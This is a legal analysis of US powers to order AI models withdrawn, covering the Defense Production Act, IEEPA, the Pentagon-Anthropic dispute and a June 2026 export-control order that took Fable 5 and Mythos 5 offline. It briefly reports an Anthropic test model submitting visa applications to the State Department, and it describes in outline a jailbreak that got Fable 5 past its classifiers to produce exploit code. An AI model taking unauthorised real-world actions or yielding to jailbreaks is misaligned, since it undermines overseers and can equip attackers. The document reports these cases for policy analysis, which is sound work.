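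Commerce could ask more questions. If the company stalled, the government could go to court under 50 U.S.C. 4556, which lets judges issue injunctions against violations of the Act. But releasing a dangerous model does not violate the Act, so a judge could only order the company to finish its report. If the company had asked for confidentiality, Commerce could not warn the public by publishing the result unless the President determined that keeping it secret was contrary to the interest of national defence.

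The order's drafters seem to have understood this. In another section, they told the Secretary of Homeland Security to study whether AI could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and to send the President recommendations for "regulating or overseeing" the training, deployment and publication of such models. They would have had little need for these recommendations if they thought Commerce could already ban a model that failed its tests.

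In the draft rule, Commerce said the reports would help it decide whether to stimulate the development of certain models, invest in the defence industry, or trust a particular model in military products. It also mentioned counteracting dangerous capabilities, but as a possible reason for investment. The stated aim of section 4.2 was the "continuous availability" of safe and reliable AI, which fits poorly with ordering a model withdrawn.

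The reports could still help an official who had found authority in another law to withdraw models. A company would find it much harder to dispute a factual finding based on its own test results than one based on an outsider's claims. The quarterly notices would also have told the government about a training run up to six months ahead.

This limit still matters. In October 2026 the White House's "super intelligence" task force told AI companies to report and remedy security incidents involving their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the task force's action to an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications to the State Department. The task force called reporting and remedying incidents a national security duty, but it remains unclear how the government would monitor compliance or punish a refusal, according to UA.News' *US requires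 AI companies to report incidents*, which relays Axios's coverage. Section 705 could probably support a demand for reports about such incidents, but it could not support a demand that companies fix their models.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The contract included Anthropic's usage policy, which the Pentagon accepted at the time. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all of the Department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate with no human involvement. AP reported during the dispute that the Pentagon maintained it had no interest in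 doing either.

On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, it could lose its contract. Officials also warned that they might designate the company a "supply chain risk", or invoke the Defense Production Act and use Claude without the company's consent. It is hard to see how both could be justified at once, because the designation implies that the military should avoid Claude, while invoking the Act implies that the military can't do without it.

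By Thursday the Pentagon seemed to be dropping the idea of using the Act. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday and mentioned only the designation and the loss of the contract. Anthropic still refused. On Friday 27 February President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) identifies the designation's legal basis as 10 U.S.C. 3252, a procurement statute meant to keep foreign adversaries out of the defence supply chain. It also notes that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the same day, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed to have kept the same two principles.

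The government therefore acted as a customer. It stopped buying Claude and remained free to discourage its contractors from using Claude, but it did not order Anthropic to stop serving anyone else. Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude after the government's actions.

The Pentagon threatened to use the Act but did not issue an order under it, so no court had one to review. Lee and colleagues expected Anthropic's lawsuit in March to test the Act's powers of compulsion, but the rulings that Harris and Cho summarise concern the supply-chain designations. The events of February 2026 are therefore not a precedent for either side. The threat doesn't show that the Act covers the terms on which a company offers an AI model, because officials can threaten to use a power they don't have. The Pentagon may also have retreated because officials thought a designation would be quicker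 or hurt more, so developers can't treat the retreat as an admission that the Act would have failed.

### The same product on other terms, or a different product

Rozenshtein analyzed the threat the day after the meeting, assuming that Hegseth meant the compulsion powers in Title I rather than the information power Biden had used. He thinks Biden's order made it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all. But this doesn't make every demand lawful, and he distinguishes between two things the Pentagon might have wanted.

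The government could have ordered Claude without the limits in Anthropic's contract. It could have described this as the same product on different terms, since the model's weights would not change. Commerce's rules normally let a company reject a priority-rated order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, but Commerce can direct otherwise. The government could also have relied on the phrase "upon such conditions" in the allocation power. Anthropic would have answered that the limits are part of the service and that it offers Claude to no one without them.

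Claude Gov, a version Anthropic had already built for national security work, could have supported either side's case. According to Lee and colleagues, it had fewer restrictions than the civilian product, which suggests that Anthropic's terms are negotiable and separate from the model. But the two disputed limits remained even for government customers. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk", though he thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

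The Pentagon might instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in safety behaviour. Rozenshtein thinks this looks much more like a new product, and it is unclear whether the Act lets the government demand one. James Baker, the former military appeals judge, reports that agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency believe they can make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily supply. He thinks that if Congress intended to grant this power, it should have said so clearly in the law, and it did not. The government's best reply is that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, and retraining could count as development.

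Rozenshtein's closest comparison is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests, ruling that Congress had chosen not to give the government this authority. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure and does not itself grant any power to compel production. The Defense Production Act does grant that power, so the Pentagon's case would have been stronger, but it would still have been new. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

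### Demanding that the product cease

A withdrawal order is the opposite of what the Pentagon wanted. In one way it is easier to defend than forced retraining, because the developer doesn't have to build anything. Baker's doubt about products that a company doesn't supply therefore doesn't apply. The developer also couldn't object that the government was making it train a model to express values it rejects, which Rozenshtein identifies as a possible First Amendment problem with retraining.

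But the government's arguments in February depended on its being a buyer. The Pentagon wanted Claude, and the dispute was about what Anthropic had to supply with it. A government ordering a model withdrawn wouldn't be buying anything, so it would again have to argue that "allocate" can mean "stop". Rozenshtein's view that the wording favours the government on contract terms doesn't help much here, because a withdrawal order involves no sale.

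His analysis is more helpful to an official who would settle for a partial withdrawal. If the words "upon such conditions" let the Pentagon strike out Anthropic's terms, they might also let Commerce impose its own. Commerce could, for example, let a developer keep offering a model only to customers the government had vetted. The developer could reply that the Pentagon was negotiating its own purchase, whereas Commerce would be rewriting contracts between private parties. It could also argue that such an order controls a civilian market and therefore needs the findings on scarcity and hardship. Still, a judge would probably accept a condition on who may use a service more readily than a complete ban.

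Officials might also try to make a model safer by ordering its developer to retrain it until it reliably refused to write attack code. The aim would be the opposite of February's, but Baker's objection to forced retraining would apply equally, because the developer doesn't yet sell the safer model and might not know how to make it. Officials could avoid that objection by suspending the existing model and letting the developer decide whether to retrain it, but they would need a power to suspend it.

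## Whether IEEPA can reach a model served by an American company

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President "prohibit" dealings, a word that Title I of the Defense Production Act lacks. A government lawyer relying on IEEPA therefore wouldn't need to argue that a power to allocate includes a power to stop. However, Congress confined the Act to dealings in which a foreigner has an interest. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists IEEPA among the "particularly promising" laws for overseeing such models, but it covers oversight in general, which is easier to justify than stopping an American company from serving Americans.

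### Declaring the emergency

The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The source of the threat must lie "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", under 50 U.S.C. 1701 (reproduced by the Treasury in the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*). Foreign hackers using a model against American banks would easily qualify, and so would a foreign government's plan to steal the weights. If officials mainly fear the model's own behaviour, the threat comes from an American data centre and the declaration would be hard to justify.

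IEEPA imposes few procedural requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* (2025) points out that, unlike several tariff laws, IEEPA doesn't require any agency to investigate or make findings of fact before the President acts. The President must publish the emergency declaration, consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", and report to Congress immediately on the threat and his response, then at least every six months. He can declare an emergency and use the powers on the same day, as President Trump did with his first IEEPA tariffs on 1 February 2025.

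An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and he can renew it indefinitely. Congress can end one by joint resolution, which the President can veto. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, counted 69 IEEPA emergencies up to January 2024, of which 39 were still in effect, including the first, which President Carter declared over the Iran hostage crisis in 1979. An official might therefore find an existing emergency that seems to fit. But section 1701(b) requires a new declaration for a new threat and forbids using the powers "for any other purpose", so the official would have to show that the model was part of the threat already declared.

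Judges rarely question a declaration of emergency, but they are more willing to ask whether the measure deals with the threat. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has said that it owes "unique deference" to the executive on whether a threat is unusual and extraordinary. In *United States v. Yoshida International* (1975), an appeals court upheld President Nixon's temporary tariffs under IEEPA's predecessor, but required a "reasonable relation" between the measure and the emergency. A developer could argue that a ban on every foreigner is a poor way to deal with a few hackers. The government would answer, correctly, that hackers lie about who they are, and that would probably satisfy a court.

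### Nine verbs and one limit

The main power is in section 1702(a)(1)(B), which lets the President investigate a long list of dealings, including use, transfer, import and export, and block them while the investigation continues. He can also "regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" them. Each dealing must involve property in which "any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

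In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court case about President Trump's tariffs, Justice Elena Kagan calculated that IEEPA's nine verbs and eleven kinds of dealing combine into 99 separate powers. One of them is to "compel" a "withdrawal". But the word comes between "transfer" and "transportation", where it almost certainly means taking money or goods out of somewhere rather than taking an AI model out of service.

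Officials might still use IEEPA's power to "compel" to make a developer close a foreign customer's account or hand back that customer's data. That power wouldn't let them take an American developer's model weights, because IEEPA allows the President to confiscate property only when the country is at war or under attack, and then only from foreigners who had a part in it.

IEEPA lets the President act by "instructions, licenses, or otherwise". Harvard Law Review objects that the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most IEEPA sanctions, has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. This seems minor, because a written instruction to one company would have much the same effect. IEEPA would also protect a developer that complied in good faith from liability to its customers. Its penalties for disobedience are far heavier than those under the Defense Production Act.

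### A firm in Munich, a student in Boston and a nurse in Ohio

Suppose an American developer serves one model from a data centre in Virginia, and officials want the model withdrawn. The developer's customers include an engineering firm in Munich, a French student in Boston and an American nurse in Ohio.

| Customer | Property with a foreign interest | Strength of the IEEPA power |
|---|---|---|
| Firm in Munich | Its contract, its payments and the answers it buys | Strong, unless the exemption for information applies |
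| French student in Boston | Her subscription | Plausible, but with little precedent |
| Nurse in Ohio | None of her own | Very weak |

The Act was written for customers like the Munich firm. OFAC's usual definition of property covers contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever", so the firm's subscription counts as property. OFAC's sanctions on Russia are a precedent for cutting off online services. Since 2024, they have barred Americans from supplying people there with cloud services for certain business and design software. Germany is an ally, but the statute applies to "any foreign country", hostile or not.

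The French student is a foreign national wherever she lives, so the Act's text covers her subscription too. It would even cover a green card holder, whom the June order against Anthropic left out. But OFAC's sanctions rules typically define a "United States person" to include anyone physically in the country, so a foreigner in Boston must obey the sanctions and isn't their target. The student also has First Amendment rights that the firm in Munich lacks. An order against her would be novel, though not obviously unlawful.

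The nurse pays an American company for a service from an American building. None of the 99 powers covers her purchase on its own. A lawful ban on foreigners would cut off her access only if the developer couldn't tell foreign customers from American ones, as in June. If officials had chosen the ban because they knew it would shut the model down for Americans, a challenger could argue that they were using IEEPA for a forbidden purpose.

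IEEPA is no easier to use against the developer itself, because the developer's American staff can use the model or train its successor without any foreigner having an interest in what they do. An IEEPA order might restrict foreign employees, but it would have the same practical drawbacks as the June order.

### Can a foreign customer or shareholder bring in the whole model?

To stop the nurse from using the model, the government would have to argue that the model itself is property in which foreigners have an interest. IEEPA requires only "any interest". Foreign customers pay to use the model, and foreigners may own part of the developer, as the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar own part of Anthropic. If ties like these are enough, the President could prohibit all use of the model.

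*Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002) gives some support to the argument that IEEPA can reach a model served by an American company. Treasury had frozen the assets of an Illinois charity that it suspected of links to terrorism. The charity replied that it was an American corporation and that no foreigner owned its property. The Seventh Circuit ruled for the government because the charity held its money for people abroad, and their beneficial interest was enough for IEEPA to apply. American legal title is therefore not a complete defence.

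A software customer is in a very different position from those beneficiaries. The Munich firm has a right to receive answers for as long as it pays, but no interest in the model itself or in other customers' access to it. Similarly, someone who books a hotel room has an interest in that room for the night, but not in the hotel or the other guests' bookings.

The argument that foreign shareholders bring an American company's model under IEEPA is also weak. Under American law, a shareholder owns shares in the company, not its assets. OFAC treats a company as sanctioned because of its ownership only if sanctioned people own at least half of it. The argument would be stronger for a developer controlled by a foreign company than for a Californian firm in which a Singaporean fund has a small stake.

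A bigger problem with both versions is that they would let a President declare an emergency and close a supermarket chain, since almost every large American company has a foreign customer or shareholder. Casey and colleagues recount that Congress did give the President sweeping peacetime powers over domestic as well as international transactions in the 1930s, when it expanded IEEPA's predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act. Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to limit such powers. A committee report on the bill listed the regulation of purely domestic transactions among the powers the bill left out. Some judges give committee reports no weight, but this one matches IEEPA's text.

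### The exemption for information

Section 1702(b)(3) is an obstacle even in the strong case, the firm in Munich. Known as the informational-materials exemption, or Berman Amendment, it denies the President authority to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "any information or informational materials". Congress added it in 1988, after the Treasury had used sanctions to stop shipments of foreign books and magazines. In 1994 Congress widened the exemption because it thought the Treasury was reading it too narrowly. The exemption now applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission", and its examples include films, artworks, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds.

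If the Munich firm asks the model to summarise a German tax ruling, the answer is information in any ordinary sense, and sending it to Germany looks like exporting it. Harvard Law Review calls both Fable and its outputs "arguably informational materials". Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, made the same argument in the first lawsuit against the June order. War on the Rocks quotes the company's claim that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", including IEEPA.

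The government has three decent replies. The first is that the answer doesn't exist until the customer asks for it. OFAC's regulations limit the exemption to materials "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, so a finished book is exempt but a commissioned one may not be. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the Third Circuit upheld that limit and the conviction of a chemical engineer who had sold software and advice to Iranian customers. This hurts the developer's case, since a model produces each answer on request. But the words "fully created" aren't in the Act, and the court relied on deference to OFAC's reading of the statute, which judges no longer give since *Loper Bright*.

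Officials could also argue that they are regulating access to a service rather than information, but the government has weakened that argument itself. In December 2025, it was defending sanctions on the International Criminal Court against Americans who said the sanctions restricted their speech. In its *Government's Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), it argued that the ban on "services" had to be read together with the informational-materials exemption, so the plaintiffs probably had nothing to fear. The government would find it awkward to argue in another case that calling something a service takes it outside the exemption.

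The third reply is that some answers are more like tools than publications. Working attack code, unlike a film or a newspaper, does something when a person runs it. I expect many judges would find this persuasive, but it supports only an order against attack code, and a withdrawal order would also stop the tax summaries.

As Rozenshtein notes, a hosted model's weights never leave the developer's servers, so there is no import or export for the exemption for information to protect. Publishing an open-weight model does send its weights abroad, and a file of numbers that anyone may download is at least arguably information in an unusual format. The government would say that nobody reads weights and that they are a component of a machine. No court appears to have settled the point, but using IEEPA looks riskier for the government against a developer about to publish weights than against one selling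 access.

The exemption doesn't protect some exports that the government already controls under export law, or anything that the espionage laws forbid. Officials could therefore strengthen an IEEPA order by first controlling the model as an export, but they would then need IEEPA much less.

The exemption may protect the student in Boston less than the firm in Munich. It covers imports "from any country" and exports "to any country", and an answer sent from Virginia to Massachusetts is neither. But in June the Commerce Department treated access by foreigners inside the United States as an export. If the government took that position again, the student could reasonably claim the exemption for exports.

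### TikTok and WeChat in 2020

Judges have considered whether IEEPA lets the government shut off an online service. In August 2020 President Trump invoked the Act against two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat. The Commerce Department wrote rules barring American companies from offering the apps in their app stores or hosting them. Federal judges blocked the rules for both apps, but for different reasons.

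The WeChat ruling rested on constitutional grounds. On 19 September 2020, Laurel Beeler, a magistrate judge in San Francisco, granted an injunction to a group of WeChat users because they raised serious questions under the First Amendment. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app, so banning it came close to silencing them in advance. The government also had narrower options, such as banning WeChat from government devices.

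The TikTok rulings relied mainly on the statute. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban on 27 September. Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia, ruling for three people who made videos on TikTok, blocked the wider restrictions on 30 October, and Nichols did the same on 7 December. Both judges thought the rules probably violated the informational-materials exemption, because TikTok's videos and pictures were informational materials. The government argued that it was regulating only contracts between companies, but the judges answered that cutting off those contracts would regulate the videos indirectly, which the Act also forbids. Nichols also relied on a separate exemption for personal communications that transfer nothing of value, and in December he added that Commerce had probably acted arbitrarily by not considering alternatives.

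No appeals court ruled on these questions, because President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021. The decisions are preliminary and don't bind other judges, but they would help an American developer a good deal, because the government lost even though TikTok's Chinese owner made the foreign interest obvious.

The developer's case would be weaker in other respects. TikTok carries videos people have already made, while a model writes its answer after the user sends a prompt, which makes OFAC's rule about finished materials relevant again. A prompt to a machine is hardly a personal communication, and a paying customer transfers something of value. The WeChat reasoning would also help the developer less, because someone who loses one model can usually switch to another.

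In 2024 Congress passed a separate law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it against a First Amendment challenge in January 2025.

### What the tariff ruling means for "regulate" and "prohibit"

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. President Trump had relied on the power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that those words "cannot bear such weight".

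The majority reasoned that "regulate" doesn't ordinarily mean "tax". The government couldn't name any other statute in which "regulate" includes a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional. None of the other verbs in IEEPA's grant of power involves raising revenue. In the Act's almost fifty years, no earlier President had used it to impose a tariff.

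Roberts also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which officials who claim a vast power must show that Congress clearly granted it. Judges become suspicious when officials find such a power in an old law that nobody has used that way before. The Court relied on the doctrine in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) when it refused to read a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules as a power to cancel $430 billion of debt. Roberts rejected the government's argument that emergency laws should be exempt from the doctrine.

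Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Kagan, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary interpretation was enough to defeat the tariffs. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, whose dissent Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, argued that the doctrine shouldn't apply to foreign affairs. The doctrine therefore had three votes out of nine, so a developer would be taking a risk by resting its whole case on it.

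The ruling does little to limit the power to "prohibit" under IEEPA, which a withdrawal order would rely on. The holding concerned taxes, and The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls it "narrow, but significant". The Court gave banning transactions as an example of what IEEPA allows, and Kagan thought that import quotas and quarantines would fit comfortably under "regulate". An order to stop serving the Munich firm would be a familiar kind of ban, as would a rule that the developer may serve only foreign customers whom the government has vetted. A fee on each foreign subscription would be different because it would raise revenue.

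The decision helps the nurse in Ohio more. The majority described the nine verbs as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and she is neither. The Court said it was not defining the full limits of the power to regulate imports, so this description isn't a holding. But if the government argued that one foreign customer brought a whole American product under IEEPA, it would be claiming a huge new power under an old statute, much as it did with tariffs. Kavanaugh's objection would also carry less weight, because a sale between two Americans barely involves foreign affairs.

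The legal theory behind an order to withdraw one model would also cover every other AI company and most other companies, though the government could fairly say that the order itself is small next to tariffs that it expected to cut the deficit by $4 trillion. Even if a company won in court, relief might come late. The lower courts paused their rulings against the tariffs, which stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided the case (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

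### Rules for cloud customers and for foreign adversaries' technology

Presidents have already built two sets of technology rules on IEEPA. Both keep close to its foreign limit.

The provisions on cloud customers in President Biden's 2023 order on AI rested on IEEPA, not the Defense Production Act. Biden told Congress in a letter that they extended an emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared in 2015. The provisions called for new records and reports on foreigners who rent computing power from American cloud companies, including to train large AI models that could help with cyber attacks, and on foreign firms that resell that computing power. Commerce proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump rescinded the order a year later.

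These provisions would have let the government learn who was training which models, but they didn't require anyone to switch a model off. They also applied to customers who rent raw computing power, not to people who only chat with a model. With similar checks on a model's users, though, a developer could obey an IEEPA order and keep serving the nurse.

The other set of rules comes from Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued in May 2019. It declared an emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information and communications technology, and it lets the Commerce Department block dealings in technology from companies under an adversary's control. In June 2024 Commerce used these rules to ban Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software to Americans and, after a few months, from sending them updates. The ban was close to a withdrawal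 order for software, and it applied to Americans at home.

Harvard Law Review argues that the order fits Fable badly because it was meant for imports and particular foreign adversaries. This is surely right for a model that an American company trained itself. The answer could change if the company had built on a Chinese open-weight model. Commerce could then argue that an adversary's firm had designed the technology, even though an American company was running it on American servers. The developer would still have the informational-materials exemption, which also applies to these rules. In 2020, judges blocked TikTok bans that rested on the same emergency.

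## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

When the government wanted a model withdrawn in June 2026, it used export control law rather than the Defense Production Act or IEEPA. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter on 12 June, and by about ten o'clock that night Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline for everyone.

### Release and warning, 9 to 11 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in their own software before hackers find them. Fable 5 was for general use. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like hacking.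 To leave a margin for error, Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too.

Accounts differ on what officials had said beforehand. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says only that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government didn't object. But Lawfare cites an official who said the administration had asked for a delay and Anthropic had declined. Approval and a request for delay are hard to reconcile, unless different agencies told the company different things.

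Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. The White House says it had threatened export controls over the matter, while a source close to Anthropic says the company acted without any such threat. The National Security Agency (NSA) was also pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so some officials favoured them before hearing of the problem.

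On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's leading models, according to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

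### The request and the letter, 12 June

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. By the source's account, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the letter arrived.

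The two sides dispute whether Anthropic refused the administration's request. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser to him, claimed that the administration asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined, according to Tom's Hardware. A source close to the company told Axios that it did not refuse to resolve the issue. These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nobody claims that Anthropic took the model down when officials first asked, and Anthropic was open about considering the jailbreak minor. But a company can't design, train and test a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so if that was the deadline, Anthropic could only have met it by withdrawing the model.

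The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, came at 5:21 p.m. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. He also explained how to apply for a licence, so on paper this was a permit requirement, not a ban.

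The order was in practice a ban. Lutnick had telephoned Amodei earlier that day, on President Trump's instructions, to warn him that the letter was coming. After reading it, Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline and called back. Lutnick told him that this was the goal. This account of the call comes from a US official, in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

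### Why a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

The order did not require Anthropic to stop serving Americans, but it distinguished between people by legal status, which Anthropic's systems did not do. Export law's term "foreign person" excludes permanent residents as well as US citizens, so checking passports would not have been enough. Anthropic could not reliably check even nationality, and it would also have needed to know the immigration status of every foreign user living in the United States.

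Business customers made this harder because a developer that sells access to a company can see the company's account but can't necessarily tell which employee is using the model. Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's American customers, has staff in Canada, so serving it as usual could have violated the order. Mistakes carried criminal penalties, which gave Anthropic good reason not to guess who was using its models.

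Mythos 5 had far fewer users, and Anthropic knew which organisations they worked for. Anthropic might have asked each organisation to keep foreign employees away from the model, but large American firms employ many foreigners, often in the technical jobs where people would use it. When Commerce later restored some organisations' access, it also had to exempt their foreign employees.

The official's account of the phone call suggests that cutting off Americans was deliberate. The account is one anonymous person's version of a private conversation, but it is consistent with the other events of that day, when officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down and not to screen its customers. If it is accurate, Commerce used a rule about foreigners to get a domestic shutdown that it might have had no power to order directly.

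The order affected many people who were not plausible suspects. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access to the models, which many of them needed for their work. Allied countries lost a tool for defending their networks, and so did the American organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to protect critical infrastructure. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

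### Two accounts of the danger

The government's public case came mostly from Sacks, who said that the jailbreak got past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Rozenshtein quotes him describing the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Lutnick's letter was vaguer. A Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reports that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg, which saw the same letter, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right if he named a risk that export law recognises but offered no evidence of it.

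Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives another possible motive. It mentions the danger that China would copy the model through distillation (training a new model on an existing one's answers). If this was the main worry, it is hard to see why the government later accepted a fix for a single jailbreak, which would do little to prevent distillation.

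Anthropic says that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Kimi K2.7 and other weaker models could also find the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. In Anthropic's view, the jailbreak unlocked only probably harmless work that its classifiers block as a precaution. By the end of June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

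Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's report. She had read the report because Anthropic chose to show it to her. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

Much of this argument is about what the jailbreak showed. Anthropic judged it by what the researchers got out of the model, which seems to have been fairly ordinary. Officials seem to have worried about what the next person might get, because Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. One official said the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell below the level of Mythos. If that was the concern, showing that Haiku 4.5 can pass the same test does little to address it. The worry is reasonable, but it depends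 on whether the technique could unlock more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says it didn't, while Sacks said it did but didn't publish the evidence.

The government's testers have not settled the matter either. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had done it, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's model-testing body. Anthropic says that the Center's researchers tested both its old and its new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". But the US official who described Lutnick's phone call said that the Center and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes as not good enough. The Center may well have thought the safeguards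 were strong overall and still wanted this gap closed. But if it thought the original safeguards were that strong, the case for an overnight emergency looks weak.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. They cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

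The government eventually accepted less than it had sought. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

Commerce then relaxed the order in two steps.

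| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign person | The same |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's own foreign employees | No change |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

In the 26 June letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" now justified access for "certain trusted partners", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. The government could vet the organisations that used it, which can partly make up for having fewer limits on what users can do. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

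On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls after an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to his post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Lutnick also recorded some promises. His 26 June letter mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". When he lifted the controls, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic's own list is more specific:

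- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release.
- Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide dedicated staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

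Anthropic says these partly continue work it was already doing, so it is unclear how many the government demanded. Given the timing, they look at least partly like conditions for release.

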